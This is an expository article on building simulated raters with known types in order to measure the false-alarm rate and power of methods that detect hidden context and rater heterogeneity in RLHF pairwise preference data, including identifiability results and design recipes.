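# Simulated raters with known types for testing methods that detect hidden context in preference data

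## Hidden context and the reason for simulating raters

A simulated rater is a program that takes the place of a human annotator. Given two responses to the same prompt, it picks one using a rule the experimenter set beforehand. Researchers use simulated raters to test statistical methods for detecting hidden context, the influences on people's choices that a dataset does not record. An analysis using such a method might suggest that the people behind a dataset fall into two groups with different tastes. Nobody can check that result against the truth when the data comes from humans, but an experimenter who built the groups into simulated raters can count how often the method detects them.

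Most work on the problem concerns chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare pairs of responses, fit a scoring model to the comparisons, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on answers from many language models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the user prefers that answer. The record of this comparison contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. A pairwise preference dataset contains thousands of such records.

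### From comparisons to a reward model

The scoring model is known as a reward model, and the usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response *a* has a utility u(*a*), a number for how good it is, and the probability that a rater picks *a* over *b* depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(*a*) − u(*b*)))

Two responses with equal utilities are equally likely to be chosen. If one response's utility is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being chosen, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. To fit the model, developers search for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. In practice, a neural network computes the utilities from the text, and developers adjust its weights to carry out this search. Adding the same constant to every utility changes no probability, so only the differences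 between utilities matter.

The formula has no term for the rater. As Liu and colleagues point out, it assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism, so real differences between people end up as noise around a common score. Developers get a complete set of scores even when this assumption fails, with no warning from the fitting procedure. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that fitting a Bradley-Terry model finds the member of that family closest to the actual choice probabilities, whatever process produced them.

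### What counts as hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as any information that affects the annotations but is not an input to the reward model. In the paper's notation, utility is u(*a*, *z*), where *z* is the hidden context and varies from one comparison to the next. The dataset preserves only the choices averaged over *z*.

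Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a company that builds an assistant for college applicants and trains it on customers' feedback, including whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers come from high-income families and would rather see something else, the grant information wins 20% of its comparisons. A Bradley-Terry fit then scores it 1.39 below the alternative, and the chatbot learns to leave it out. But showing the information can still be better for customers on average. If a high-income customer loses 1 unit of utility by seeing it and a low-income customer gains 10, the average gain is 1.2 units. The fit doesn't reflect this because a comparison records only which option each customer prefers. The paper proves more generally that, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank responses by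 Borda count, the average rate at which each response beats the others, and that this ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility.

A population with no income groups could produce the same gap of 1.39 if every customer picked the grant information one time in five. A method for detecting hidden groups has to tell these two populations apart.

The paper describes four sources of hidden context. Raters may have different values, as in the grant example. A dataset may combine several objectives. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, for example, raters made some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both does not receive the criterion as an input. Raters may also respond to circumstances that the model cannot observe, such as the month in which they gave the label. Finally, people choose irrationally or noisily. The paper models a noisy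 rater as someone who has a fixed utility for each response but perceives it with a new random error each time, and this error serves as *z*.

This last source makes the definition very wide, because a single rater with constant tastes who chooses inconsistently is enough to produce hidden context. That breadth is convenient for a theory of what reward models learn, since one formalism covers every case. But many users of detection methods only want to know whether people stably differ from one another, and the remedy depends on the answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) observe in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that inconsistency calls for averaging out noise, while stable differences may call for personalised models. They use the term "persistent disagreement" only for the part that comes from stable differences between raters.

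Stable differences between raters are usually described by rater type, a stable way of valuing responses that a group of raters shares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives each type its own reward function, because a separate function for every individual is impractical with finite data. A rater of a given type can still judge the same pair differently at different times. The exception is a special case, described in *Judging with Confidence* (2025), in which each annotator has a fixed judgement on every pair, so all disagreement is between annotators.

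Human raters are far from that special case. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on three occasions. They also compared prompts with the same meaning but different wording in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, and 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Forced choices between two responses may well be more consistent than these ratings. Still, a method that treats all inconsistency as a sign of different types would find plenty of inconsistency in data from a single type.

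### Two families of detector

Some detectors work on anonymous data, meaning comparisons stored without a rater identifier. The best known is distributional preference learning (DPL), by Siththaranjan and colleagues, in which the reward model outputs a spread of utilities for each response instead of a single score. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sorts the many related methods that followed into models that output a mean and a variance, models that output probabilities over fixed score levels, and ensembles of several reward models. *MiCRo* (2025) instead fits a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each unseen subpopulation. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops a formal test of whether pooled comparisons fit the Bradley-Terry model at all. Shirali and colleagues prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in general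 represent a mixture of such models, so a bad fit may indicate several rater types, but it may equally indicate one type whose choices follow some other formula.

In the talk *Preference Learning in Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell (2023) called detection the main use of DPL, with high variance in the scores as a cue to go back and inspect the data. The DPL paper summarises a dataset by r², the share of variation in utility that the responses themselves account for, and attributes the remainder to hidden context. On HH-RLHF, the version with a mean and a variance gave 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined. The version with fixed score levels gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the two criteria lowered r² under both versions, as it should. But neither single-criterion dataset had an r² close to 1, and 0.53 is the value for mixed data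 under one version and for harmlessness data alone under the other. Someone who obtains 0.53 on a new dataset cannot tell from these numbers whether it contains different types. The single-criterion datasets also do not show what r² to expect without hidden context, because their raters had their own tastes and were sometimes inattentive.

The other family of detectors needs rater-linked data, in which an identifier links each person's choices. If one rater chooses *a* on two consecutive days while another chooses *b* both times, the difference between them looks stable. Repeated choices by the same rater can distinguish stable differences from wavering, whereas anonymous forced choices on a single pair cannot, as Saravanan and colleagues prove. Such repeated choices are scarce. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) notes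 that a January 2024 dataset from Arena, a public site where users vote between models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, raters for widely used RLHF datasets are rarely asked to judge the same output twice.

### False alarms, power and effect size

A detector can fail by reporting types that don't exist or by missing types that do. The false-alarm rate, also called the Type I error rate or the size of the test, is how often it reports different types when there is only one. Detection power is how often it reports different types when they exist. *NLPStatTest* (2020), a toolkit for comparing language systems, defines power more generally as the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true.

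A small example shows how the two quantities behave. Suppose 100 raters judge the same pair of responses, *a* and *b*, on two days. The detector counts the raters who give the same answer both times and reports different types if there are 59 or more. In a population with one type, where everybody picks *a* with probability 0.5 on each day, a rater repeats the first answer half the time. The count then reaches 59 by chance in about 4% of datasets. Now suppose half the raters pick *a* with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.3. The pooled votes still split evenly, but a rater now repeats the first answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and the detector reports different types in about 46% of datasets.

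| Population | Raters | Matching answers needed for a report | Datasets with a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type, picks *a* with probability 0.5 | 100 | 59 | 4% |
| Two types, 0.7 and 0.3 | 100 | 59 | 46% |
| Two types, 0.9 and 0.1 | 100 | 59 | over 99% |
| Two types, 0.7 and 0.3 | 400 | 217 | 94% |

The distance between the types is the effect size, and power rises steeply with it. Power also rises with the number of raters, as the last row shows with the threshold set to keep false alarms at about 5%. A reported power of 94% is therefore hard to interpret without the effect size, the sample size and the false-alarm rate. *Statistical Reliability of 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies (Extended Version)* (2020) notes that lower power also makes a positive report less likely to be true.

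The detector's 4% false-alarm rate holds only when the responses are evenly matched. In a single-type population where everybody picks *a* with probability 0.7 because *a* is better, each rater again repeats the first answer with probability 0.58, and the detector raises a false alarm in 46% of datasets. Anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate therefore has to say which single-type population it came from.

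### What human data lack and planted populations supply

Estimating either rate requires many datasets for which the right answer is known, and human data do not come with one. *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data* (2025) notes that the true data-generating mechanism is unknown in a study on real data but fully known in a simulation, because the researcher constructed it. With human annotators, a report of two types may be a discovery or a false alarm, and a report of none may mean that the annotators are alike or that the detector is weak.

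There are partial ways around this. HH-RLHF records which criterion its raters used, so a researcher can withhold that label and test whether a detector finds the mixture in real choices. However, this covers only one contrast between two criteria, at one strength. Drawing many random subsets from the dataset does not help much because, as Morris, White and Crowther (2017) observe in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, resampling typically explores only one mechanism, whose true form remains unknown. If the data link choices to raters, a researcher can also shuffle the identifiers among the people who judged the same pair. This removes any link between person and choice and gives a fair basis for counting some false alarms. It does not help measure power, since it cannot create types of a known strength.

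A planted population is a set of simulated raters whose types, shares and noise the experimenter chooses in advance. A population with only one type is a null population. The detector's false-alarm rate is the share of null datasets in which it reports more than one type. The experimenter can then add a second type, move it further from the first or make it rarer, and record the detector's power at each setting. Language researchers already plan other experiments this way, and *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends estimating power from simulations run under stated assumptions.

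The experimenter first specifies how many types of rater there are, how each type values responses, how common each type is, how inconsistently raters choose, and how many choices each rater makes. Morris and colleagues advise also settling the aims, the target, the methods under test and the performance measures at this stage. The experimenter then builds the raters by using explicit reward functions, attaching simulated labels to real prompts and responses, or prompting a language model to choose as a described person would.

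The simulated raters need to be checked before any detector runs. A simple way is to generate one very large dataset and confirm that the types choose at the specified rates. The detector is then tested on null populations first, and afterward on populations with several types. In these tests, it may receive only the information it would have in practice. A method meant for anonymous data fails this condition if it receives the rater's identifier or type by any route. Morris and colleagues list confusing the information available to the simulator with the information available to the estimator among the standard pitfalls.

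Applying these results to human raters still requires a separate argument. A detector may have 90% power on simulated raters whose choices vary exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, but far less on people whose answers also shift with the wording of the prompt.

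## Which differences between raters a dataset can reveal

An experimenter who simulates two types of rater must decide what the dataset will record. It may hold one or several choices per rater, with or without rater identifiers, and may let raters decline to choose. This decision should come before the choice of types, because some formats erase some differences between types, and no detector can then find them. An experimenter who overlooks this will blame the detector for a fault in the experiment's design.

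Statisticians call a quantity identifiable from a data format if any two populations that differ in it produce different data in the long run. If two different populations produce the same data in the long run, neither a larger sample nor a better estimator can tell them apart.

### Three quantities for one pair

Saravanan and colleagues work out what is identifiable for a single pair of responses, *a* and *b*. They begin with the answer a rater would give if free to decline. A preference for *a* counts as +1, a preference for *b* as −1, and anything else, such as a tie, a refusal or a sense that the two cannot be compared, as 0. Each rater has a stable type, and *m* is the average answer that a rater of that type would give over many repetitions. Someone who picks *a* 80% of the time and *b* otherwise has *m* = 0.6. Three quantities then describe the population:

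- μ, the mean preference, is the average of *m* over raters.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of *m* across raters.
- α, the non-binary mass, is the share of answers that are 0.

Because τ is the variance of raters' averages, wavering does not contribute to it. If all raters have the same *m*, τ is zero no matter how often individual raters change their minds.

In most preference datasets, raters have to choose one option, and their choices are stored anonymously. The paper assumes that a rater with no preference tosses a fair coin, which makes the probability of a label for *a* equal to (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in that formula, so anonymous forced choices identify only μ. The paper also proves that, for a given μ, α can take any value up to 1 − |μ|, and τ any value up to 1 − α − μ².

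Suppose 70% of labels favour *a*, so that μ = 0.4. Then τ could be 0, with every rater picking *a* with probability 0.7. It could also be 0.84, with 70% of raters always picking *a* and the other 30% always picking *b*. A million more anonymous labels would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not narrow the range of possible values for τ.

### Repeat labels by the same rater

Asking the same rater twice is enough to determine τ. If a rater picks *a* with probability *p*, including any picks made by coin toss, two answers from that rater differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The average of this probability over all raters is the disagreement within a rater. If two raters chosen at random give one answer each, the answers are independent and each is *a* with the population's average probability, so they differ with probability 2 × (average *p*) × (1 − average *p*).

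Subtracting the within-rater figure from the between-rater figure leaves twice the average of *p*² minus twice the square of the average *p*. That is twice the variance of *p*. Since *m* = 2*p* − 1, the variance of *m* is four times the variance of *p*, and twice the variance of *p* is half of τ:

disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = τ/2

The following populations all split 50/50 on the pair.

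| Population | Disagreement between raters | Disagreement within a rater | τ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every rater prefers *a* or *b* at random each time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal types, picking *a* with probability 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Two equal camps, always *a* and always *b* | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No rater has a preference, and forced answers are coin tosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

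The identity also fixes the small detector described earlier, which counted matching answers and raised false alarms when a single type picked *a* with probability 0.7. In that population, two answers differ 42% of the time whether they come from one rater or two, so the gap and τ are both zero.

Saravanan and colleagues estimate τ by averaging the products of repeated labels and subtracting the square of the mean anonymous label. In small samples this estimate tends to be too low, because the square of a noisy mean is, on average, larger than the square of the true mean. The average shortfall is (1 − μ²)/*n*, where *n* is the number of anonymous labels. With ten labels on an evenly split pair, it is 0.1, enough to hide a modest planted difference. The paper gives a corrected version without this bias.

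A more serious problem is the assumption that a rater's two answers are independent once the type is fixed, which fails if raters remember their first answer. Suppose every rater tosses a coin the first time and, on the repeat, recalls and copies the earlier answer 36% of the time and tosses again otherwise. The two answers then differ in 32% of cases, exactly as with the 0.8 and 0.2 types, so the estimate of τ is 0.36 even though the population has only one type. An experimenter testing a detector built on repeats should therefore include a null population whose raters remember their earlier answers.

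Even a sound estimate of τ does not identify the cause of the difference it measures. Saravanan and colleagues point out that stable variation may come from different values, different readings of the instructions, or different rating rubrics. A simulation can include any of these as types, but a detector will treat them alike if they produce the same choice probabilities.

### Letting raters abstain

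With a "no preference" button, α can be observed directly as the share of raters who press it, and the other raters' labels then give μ. The button does not help with τ, because raters who choose at random between two definite preferences and raters in two fixed camps never press it, and in both populations the labels split evenly. Repeats distinguish these two populations, but they produce the same data from raters who waver between definite preferences and from raters who have no preference and toss a coin. Only a dataset with both repeats and abstentions identifies all three quantities.

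Raters without a preference may not choose as evenly as a fair coin when forced to pick. If they lean towards one response, the forced labels no longer identify even μ. For example, suppose 40% of raters have no preference and the rest split evenly, so that μ = 0. If the undecided raters pick *a* three times in four, perhaps because it is longer, *a* wins 60% of the labels. A population in which 60% of raters prefer *a* and none are undecided would produce the same data. The general formula in the paper replaces μ with μ + *c*α, where *c* measures the lean from −1 to +1. An experimenter can add such a lean to simulated raters to test whether a detector reports it as a preference.

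A single button also combines reasons for abstaining that may matter separately. One rater may press it because the responses are equally good, and another because they are good in ways that can't be compared, but the count gives only the total. With separate buttons, an analyst can measure how often raters abstain for each reason. When the same rater sees the abstention option twice, the analyst can also learn whether the tendency to abstain is a stable trait, and whether raters who abstain more also tend to favour a particular response when they do choose.

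Saravanan and colleagues ran a simulation to check how these results play out with limited data. They built three kinds of pair:

- Pairs with τ and α both at 0.02, where the right remedy is to average out noise.
- Pairs with τ at 0.35 and α at 0.02, where personalised models are the remedy.
- Pairs with τ at 0.02 and α at 0.35, where the developer should query raters further or hold back from a decision.

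All three kinds used the same set of values for μ, so their anonymous forced choices followed the same distribution. The analyst received 512 anonymous labels for each pair, along with a calibration set of 2 to 64 repeat pairs, the same number of abstention labels, or both. The analyst then had to name the right remedy, using a cut-off of 0.15 for both τ and α.

With anonymous labels alone, accuracy stayed near chance. Adding repeats let the analyst recognise the pairs with high τ but not those with high α. Adding abstention labels instead let the analyst recognise the pairs with high α but not tell the other two kinds apart. The analyst recovered all three remedies only when the data included both repeats and abstention labels.

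The simulated raters obeyed the theorem's assumptions exactly, so this outcome confirms the algebra but is not evidence about whether people behave this way. The paper acknowledges this limit and claims no benchmark result. The precision is also modest. On an evenly split pair with τ = 0.02, the paper's variance formula implies that 64 repeat pairs still leave a standard error of about 0.125, which is almost as large as the distance to the cut-off.

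### The matched-population check

The same paper proves that a test using only anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish a population with one type from a population with several if both have the same μ on every pair. The probability of a false alarm on the first population and the probability of a miss on the second add up to exactly 1, so the test's power equals its false-alarm rate. A test that raises false alarms in 5% of datasets will detect two fixed camps in only 5% of datasets, however many labels are collected.

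A planted difference of this kind is useless for comparing detectors, but it is a good way to check the simulation. The experimenter builds one population of raters who choose at random and another split into two equal camps, generates many anonymous datasets from each, and runs the detector on all of them. The detector should report hidden context at the same rate for both populations, within sampling error. With 1,000 datasets from each population and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a gap of more than about 2 percentage points would be suspicious. DPL should also produce the same spread of utilities for both.

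If the rates differ, the detector has received information that the format was supposed to withhold. The type may have leaked through a leftover identifier, the order of the rows (for instance, if the program wrote all of one type's choices first), or the prompts. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) assumes that the prompts a rater sees are unrelated to the rater's type. A simulation that gives one type more coding questions breaks this assumption and lets a detector tell the types apart by the subject of their prompts.

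The check also requires a different rater for every label. Suppose instead that 50 raters each label the pair twice. If every vote is random, the number of votes for *a* has a standard deviation of 5 across datasets. If the raters are drawn at random from two groups with fixed, opposite preferences, the standard deviation is about 7, because each rater's two votes always match. A detector that pools many such pairs might be able to use this extra variation even without rater identifiers.

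### What several pairs add

The analysis so far has not assumed any connection between pairs, and Saravanan and colleagues allow a type's preferences on different pairs to be related in any way. Planted populations usually have more structure, because a reward function gives each response a utility, and these utilities relate a type's preferences across pairs. Under this assumption, anonymous choices can sometimes contain information about the types.

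Pooled comparisons sometimes contain no evidence that raters differ. Suppose there are three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, and two Bradley-Terry types. One type assigns the responses utilities of 2, 0 and −2, and the other assigns −2, 0 and 2. A rater of the first type picks *a* over *b* with probability 0.881, and a rater of the second type does so with probability 0.119. In an equal mix of the two types, the probability of picking *a* over *b* is exactly 50%, and the same is true of the other two pairs. The pooled data therefore match those of a single type that finds all three responses equally good.

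Chidambaram and colleagues prove the general version for rewards that are a weighted sum of features, such as relevance and style. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has the same weights with the signs reversed, raters split 50/50 on every pair of responses, so comparing more pairs does not help. An experimenter who includes equal shares of opposite types in anonymous pairwise data has built another matched population, perhaps by accident.

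Unequal shares leave a trace. If 70% of raters belong to the first type and 30% to the second, the pooled probabilities are:

P(*a* over *b*) = P(*b* over *c*) = 0.7 × 0.881 + 0.3 × 0.119 = 0.652

P(*a* over *c*) = 0.7 × 0.982 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.693

If a single Bradley-Terry rater picks *a* over *b* with probability 0.652, the rater's utility for *a* is 0.629 higher than for *b*. The difference between *b* and *c* is the same, so *a* leads *c* by 1.258, and the rater should pick *a* over *c* with probability 0.779. In the pooled data, that probability is only 0.693. With enough labels, a test of fit will detect that no single Bradley-Terry rater produced these data.

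A single type can produce the same three numbers, so they don't show that the population contains several types. Suppose every rater has utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for *a*, *b* and *c*, and answers at random on 60% of the comparisons through inattention. The probability of picking *a* over *b* is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.881 = 0.652, and for *a* over *c* it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.982 = 0.693. The match is exact and would persist with any number of responses, because mixing a type with its opposite in shares of 70% and 30% always has the same effect on pooled choices as a 60% rate of random answers.

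The noise law, the curve that turns a utility difference into a choice probability, has changed. The Bradley-Terry model assumes a logistic curve, and the inattentive raters follow a flatter one. Any curve that passes through 0.652 at one step of utility and 0.693 at two steps would fit the choices equally well. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) uses a model of this kind, with one reward function for all choices and an unknown noise law. If the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit the data, the wrong assumption could be the logistic curve or the single rater type.

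Repeats can separate these explanations. The next table compares the mixture with two versions of inattention. All three populations produce identical anonymous data on every pair. The figures are for *a* against *b*, where disagreement between raters is 0.454 in each population.

| Population | Disagreement within a rater | τ |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposite types, 70% and 30% | 0.210 | 0.487 |
| One type, each rater inattentive on 60% of choices | 0.454 | 0 |
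| One set of utilities, 60% of raters always inattentive | 0.384 | 0.139 |

The last row is an awkward case for a method that detects types. Its raters differ stably, so τ is above zero, but they differ in how careful they are and share the same utilities wherever they pay attention. A positive report is therefore a false alarm unless the experimenter defined careless raters as a separate type before running the test.

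### When misfit does point to types

Some patterns in pooled data rule out more than the logistic curve. Economists face the same problem with consumer choices, and *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) sorts patterns by which of three explanations they allow. The first is a single utility scale, where the probability of choosing the higher-utility option can follow any curve that rises with the utility difference. The second keeps the single scale but lets some pairs be harder to compare, as when two insurance plans differ in many features at once. The third is a mixture of types, each with its own utility scale, where no pair is harder to compare than its utilities imply.

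The table applies these explanations to the 70/30 mixture and to three patterns that Si discusses. Each row lists the probabilities of choosing *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *a* over *c*.

| Pooled probabilities | One scale, any noise law | One scale, some pairs harder | Several types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.652, 0.652, 0.693 | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 0.84, 0.58, 0.61 | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
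| 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |
| 0.67, 0.67, 0.33 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

The second row comes from an experiment on snacks, with KitKat as *a*, M&M's as *b* and fruit snacks as *c*. On a single scale, fruit snacks rank lowest, so KitKat should beat them by at least as much as it beats M&M's. But KitKat wins 84% of its comparisons with M&M's and only 61% with fruit snacks. Si shows that a population of four groups with fixed rankings reproduces these figures exactly. The largest group, 58% of the population, ranks KitKat first and fruit snacks last, and another 39% put fruit snacks first. However, a single type of rater that finds chocolate hard to compare with fruit would also fit the figures.

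In the last row, the majority prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Three equal groups with the rankings *abc*, *bca* and *cab* produce this cycle, but a rater with one consistent ranking cannot, however noisy or difficult the comparisons are. The cycle is strong evidence for several types if the analyst assumes that individual raters do not have circular preferences and has enough data to rule out chance. The third row can come from a single type that finds *a* hard to compare with *c*, but not from any mixture of types.

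Si also developed a statistical test and applied it to the snack data and to an experiment in which people judged the similarity of images. In both, types alone explained the pooled choices better than comparison difficulty did. They accounted for more of the actual data and ruled out more randomly generated data. Mixtures of types are therefore a realistic source of misfit. But because both analyses used only pooled choices, they do not establish that the groups exist.

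Bradley-Terry raters alone therefore make too easy a null population for a simulation. If every single-type dataset follows the Bradley-Terry formula and all misfit comes from planted types, a detector that measures misfit rather than hidden types will look excellent. Null populations with inattentive raters, and with some pairs that all raters find hard, would show that the detector mistakes misfit for hidden types.

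### Linking different choices by the same person

Datasets with true repeats are rare, but rater identifiers can help even when no rater sees the same pair twice. For example, two opposite types in equal shares can't be detected from anonymous pairs. But if each rater compares *a* with *b* and then *b* with *c*, a rater of either type picks the first response in both pairs or the second in both 79% of the time. A single type that finds the responses equally good would do so 50% of the time, so linking each rater's two answers makes the mixture easy to detect.

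Shirali and colleagues turn this idea into an estimator. They first prove that with at least two types of rater and any continuous noise distribution, anonymous data do not determine even the ranking of responses by average utility. They also prove that no M-estimator, meaning any method that fits a model by minimising a loss over the data, can reliably recover from such data how much the utility difference between two responses varies across types.

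Their remedy needs only two comparisons labelled by the same person. They train a model to predict the joint outcome of two such comparisons. When they then give it the same comparison twice, its prediction estimates the average of *p*² across raters. A second query, which pairs the comparison with its reverse, lets them work out the average *p*. These two averages give the variance of *p*, which is a quarter of τ, even if the data contain no true repeats. The method relies on the model generalising from pairs of different comparisons to pairs of identical ones, and a simulation with known τ is a good way to test this.

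To express the variation in units of utility, the estimator divides the variance of *p* by the squared slope of the noise curve at the average utility difference. This treats the curve as a straight line, which makes the estimate too low when preferences are strong. For the types that pick *a* with probability 0.8 and 0.2, the variance of *p* is 0.09 and the slope is 0.25, so the estimate is 0.09 / 0.25² = 1.44. The true utility differences are 1.39 and −1.39, which have a variance of 1.92. Estimates from this formula are therefore not directly comparable with effect sizes planted in utilities.

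With many choices from each rater, an analyst can also recover that rater's own reward function. Chidambaram and colleagues show that this works when the rewards are a weighted sum of features and the pairs vary in enough independent directions. The number of varied pairs each rater must judge grows with the number of weights and would be very large for a realistic reward model.

### Choosing among three responses

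Chidambaram and colleagues propose another change of format that requires no identifiers, in which each rater sees three responses and picks the best. In the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of picking a response is proportional to e raised to its utility. The type with utilities of 2, 0 and −2 for *a*, *b* and *c* then picks them 87%, 12% and 2% of the time. For the opposite type, the percentages for *a* and *c* are swapped. An equal mix of the two types picks *a* and *c* 44% of the time each and *b* 12%.

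A single type could also produce these three shares by liking *a* and *c* equally and *b* less. But that type would pick *a* over *b* in 79% of pairwise comparisons, while the mixture does so in 50%. The analyst can rule out the single type only by combining choices from different sets of options, so the general theorem, which the paper takes from econometrics, requires the features of the responses to vary widely across questions. It also requires rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, raters whose types are unrelated to the options they see, and a distribution of weights without extremely heavy tails. Under these conditions, one choice among three options from each of infinitely many raters identifies the whole distribution of types.

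The paper tests this with simulated raters whose types are known. The responses are short phrases from a personality inventory, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five traits. Three personalities weight the traits differently, and the second is the exact opposite of the first. These two each make up 30% of raters, so they cancel out in pairwise data, and the third makes up the other 40%. Each rater makes one choice, from either two phrases or three. A clustering algorithm called EM-DPO then sorts the raters into types and trains a language model for each type. For each personality, the table shows how often the best-suited model ranks phrases as that personality would. It also shows results for a single model trained on all raters and for models trained with the true types.

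| Training | Personality 1 | Personality 2 | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 |
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 |
| True types known | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 |

Choices among three options improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, as the theorem suggests, and slightly reduced it for the third. The improvement closes less than a third of the gap to the models trained with known types. Identifiability assumes unlimited data and an ideal method, and the practical algorithm used here recovered only part of the information that the format made available. The scores also somewhat overstate how well the clustering worked, because each personality is scored with whichever fitted model suits it best. Accuracy can therefore be slightly above 0.5 even if the clustering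 has not really recovered the types.

Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) find in *Identifying Behavioral Types* that the shares of different types can be recovered from pooled choices in a single set of options only if there are at least as many options as types. Suppose raters must choose between two responses, and an analyst knows that three types pick response *a* with probability 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. An even split could mean that everybody belongs to the middle type or that the population is divided equally between the outer two. Observing choices on several occasions helps identify the shares.

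Kops and colleagues note that the types in such models may be different people or different states of the same person at different times. A single choice per rater cannot distinguish these cases, however many options there are. Suppose each rater switches at random between utilities of 2, 0 and −2 and utilities of −2, 0 and 2. This population gives the same answers to any one-off question as a population split into two stable types, although its raters do not stably differ. Only repeat questions to the same people can tell the two populations apart. The switching population therefore belongs among the null populations for any detector that claims to find types of rater from choices among three options.

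## Building raters from chosen reward functions

The most direct way to build a population of simulated raters is to write a reward function for each type and have a program use it to choose between responses. Each response can be a single number or a short list of features instead of text. Because the experimenter writes every function, they can use a formula to calculate the probability of each choice and how much the types disagree before drawing any labels.

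### The recipe

Suppose an experimenter wants two types of rater who both prefer accurate responses, but one type likes long responses and the other likes short ones.

The experimenter first creates the response space, which in this example contains 200 responses. Each response has two features, accuracy and length, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. Detection is easy when the detector receives these two numbers, because they are exactly what the raters respond to. Adding features that don't affect any rater's choices makes detection harder. Using text makes it harder still, since the detector then has to extract accuracy and length from the wording.

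Each type then needs a utility function. For example, the first type might value a response at accuracy + 0.5 × length, and the second at accuracy − 0.5 × length. Without noise, the two types choose differently on about 30% of random pairs. With length weights of ±0.1 they would differ on 6% of pairs, and with weights of ±1 on 50%. For features of this kind, the share of pairs on which they differ equals the angle between their weight vectors divided by 180 degrees.

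This conversion helps because the size of a weight is hard to interpret on its own. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates responses with 20 features and gives a second, biased rater the first rater's weights plus a step in a random direction. The length of the step sets the effect size. By the angle rule, a step of length 1 makes the two raters disagree on only about 7% of pairs, because the first rater's weight vector is about 4.5 long. Even a very long step raises disagreement to only about 50% on average, so this design cannot produce two types with opposite tastes.

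*Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) draws weights for three features from −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives 125 possible reward functions. In *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), a biased annotator treats a few randomly chosen items as a fixed amount better or worse than their true scores. Such a bias is easy to miss because few pairs contain an affected item. If 5 items out of 100 are affected, only about 10% of pairs contain one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses trained reward models with different objectives as the annotators for one of its datasets.

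The shares of the types matter as much as the distance between them. If the first type has share *s* and the two types pick *a* with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the persistent disagreement on that pair is:

τ = 4*s*(1 − *s*)(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 4*s*(1 − *s*) is 1 when the types have equal shares, but falls to 0.36 when one type makes up 10% of raters and to 0.19 at 5%. A rare type may also be missing from the data. If the program draws 20 raters at random from a population where one type has a 5% share, about 36% of datasets will have no raters of that type. The experimenter can avoid this by fixing the number of raters of each type, but the resulting power then applies only to samples that include the rare type.

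After choosing a noise rule (described below), the experimenter sets the number of raters and the number of labels from each. For a fixed total number of labels, using more raters improves the estimate of each type's share but leaves less information about each rater. If every rater gives only one label, rater identifiers add no information. In the running example, a rater who judges 2 random pairs has a 50% chance of seeing at least one on which the types differ, and a rater who judges 10 has a 97% chance. The Arena dataset mentioned earlier is close to the 2-pair case.

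The design must also specify which raters see the same pairs. If every rater judges every pair, a detector can compare raters directly, but 50 raters and 100 responses would require 247,500 labels. If no two raters share a pair, the detector can connect one rater's choices with another's only through a model of utility. A compromise is to give every rater the same small core of pairs and choose the rest at random. Detection is much easier if the types disagree on the core pairs, so anyone who reports power for such a design should say how they chose the core.

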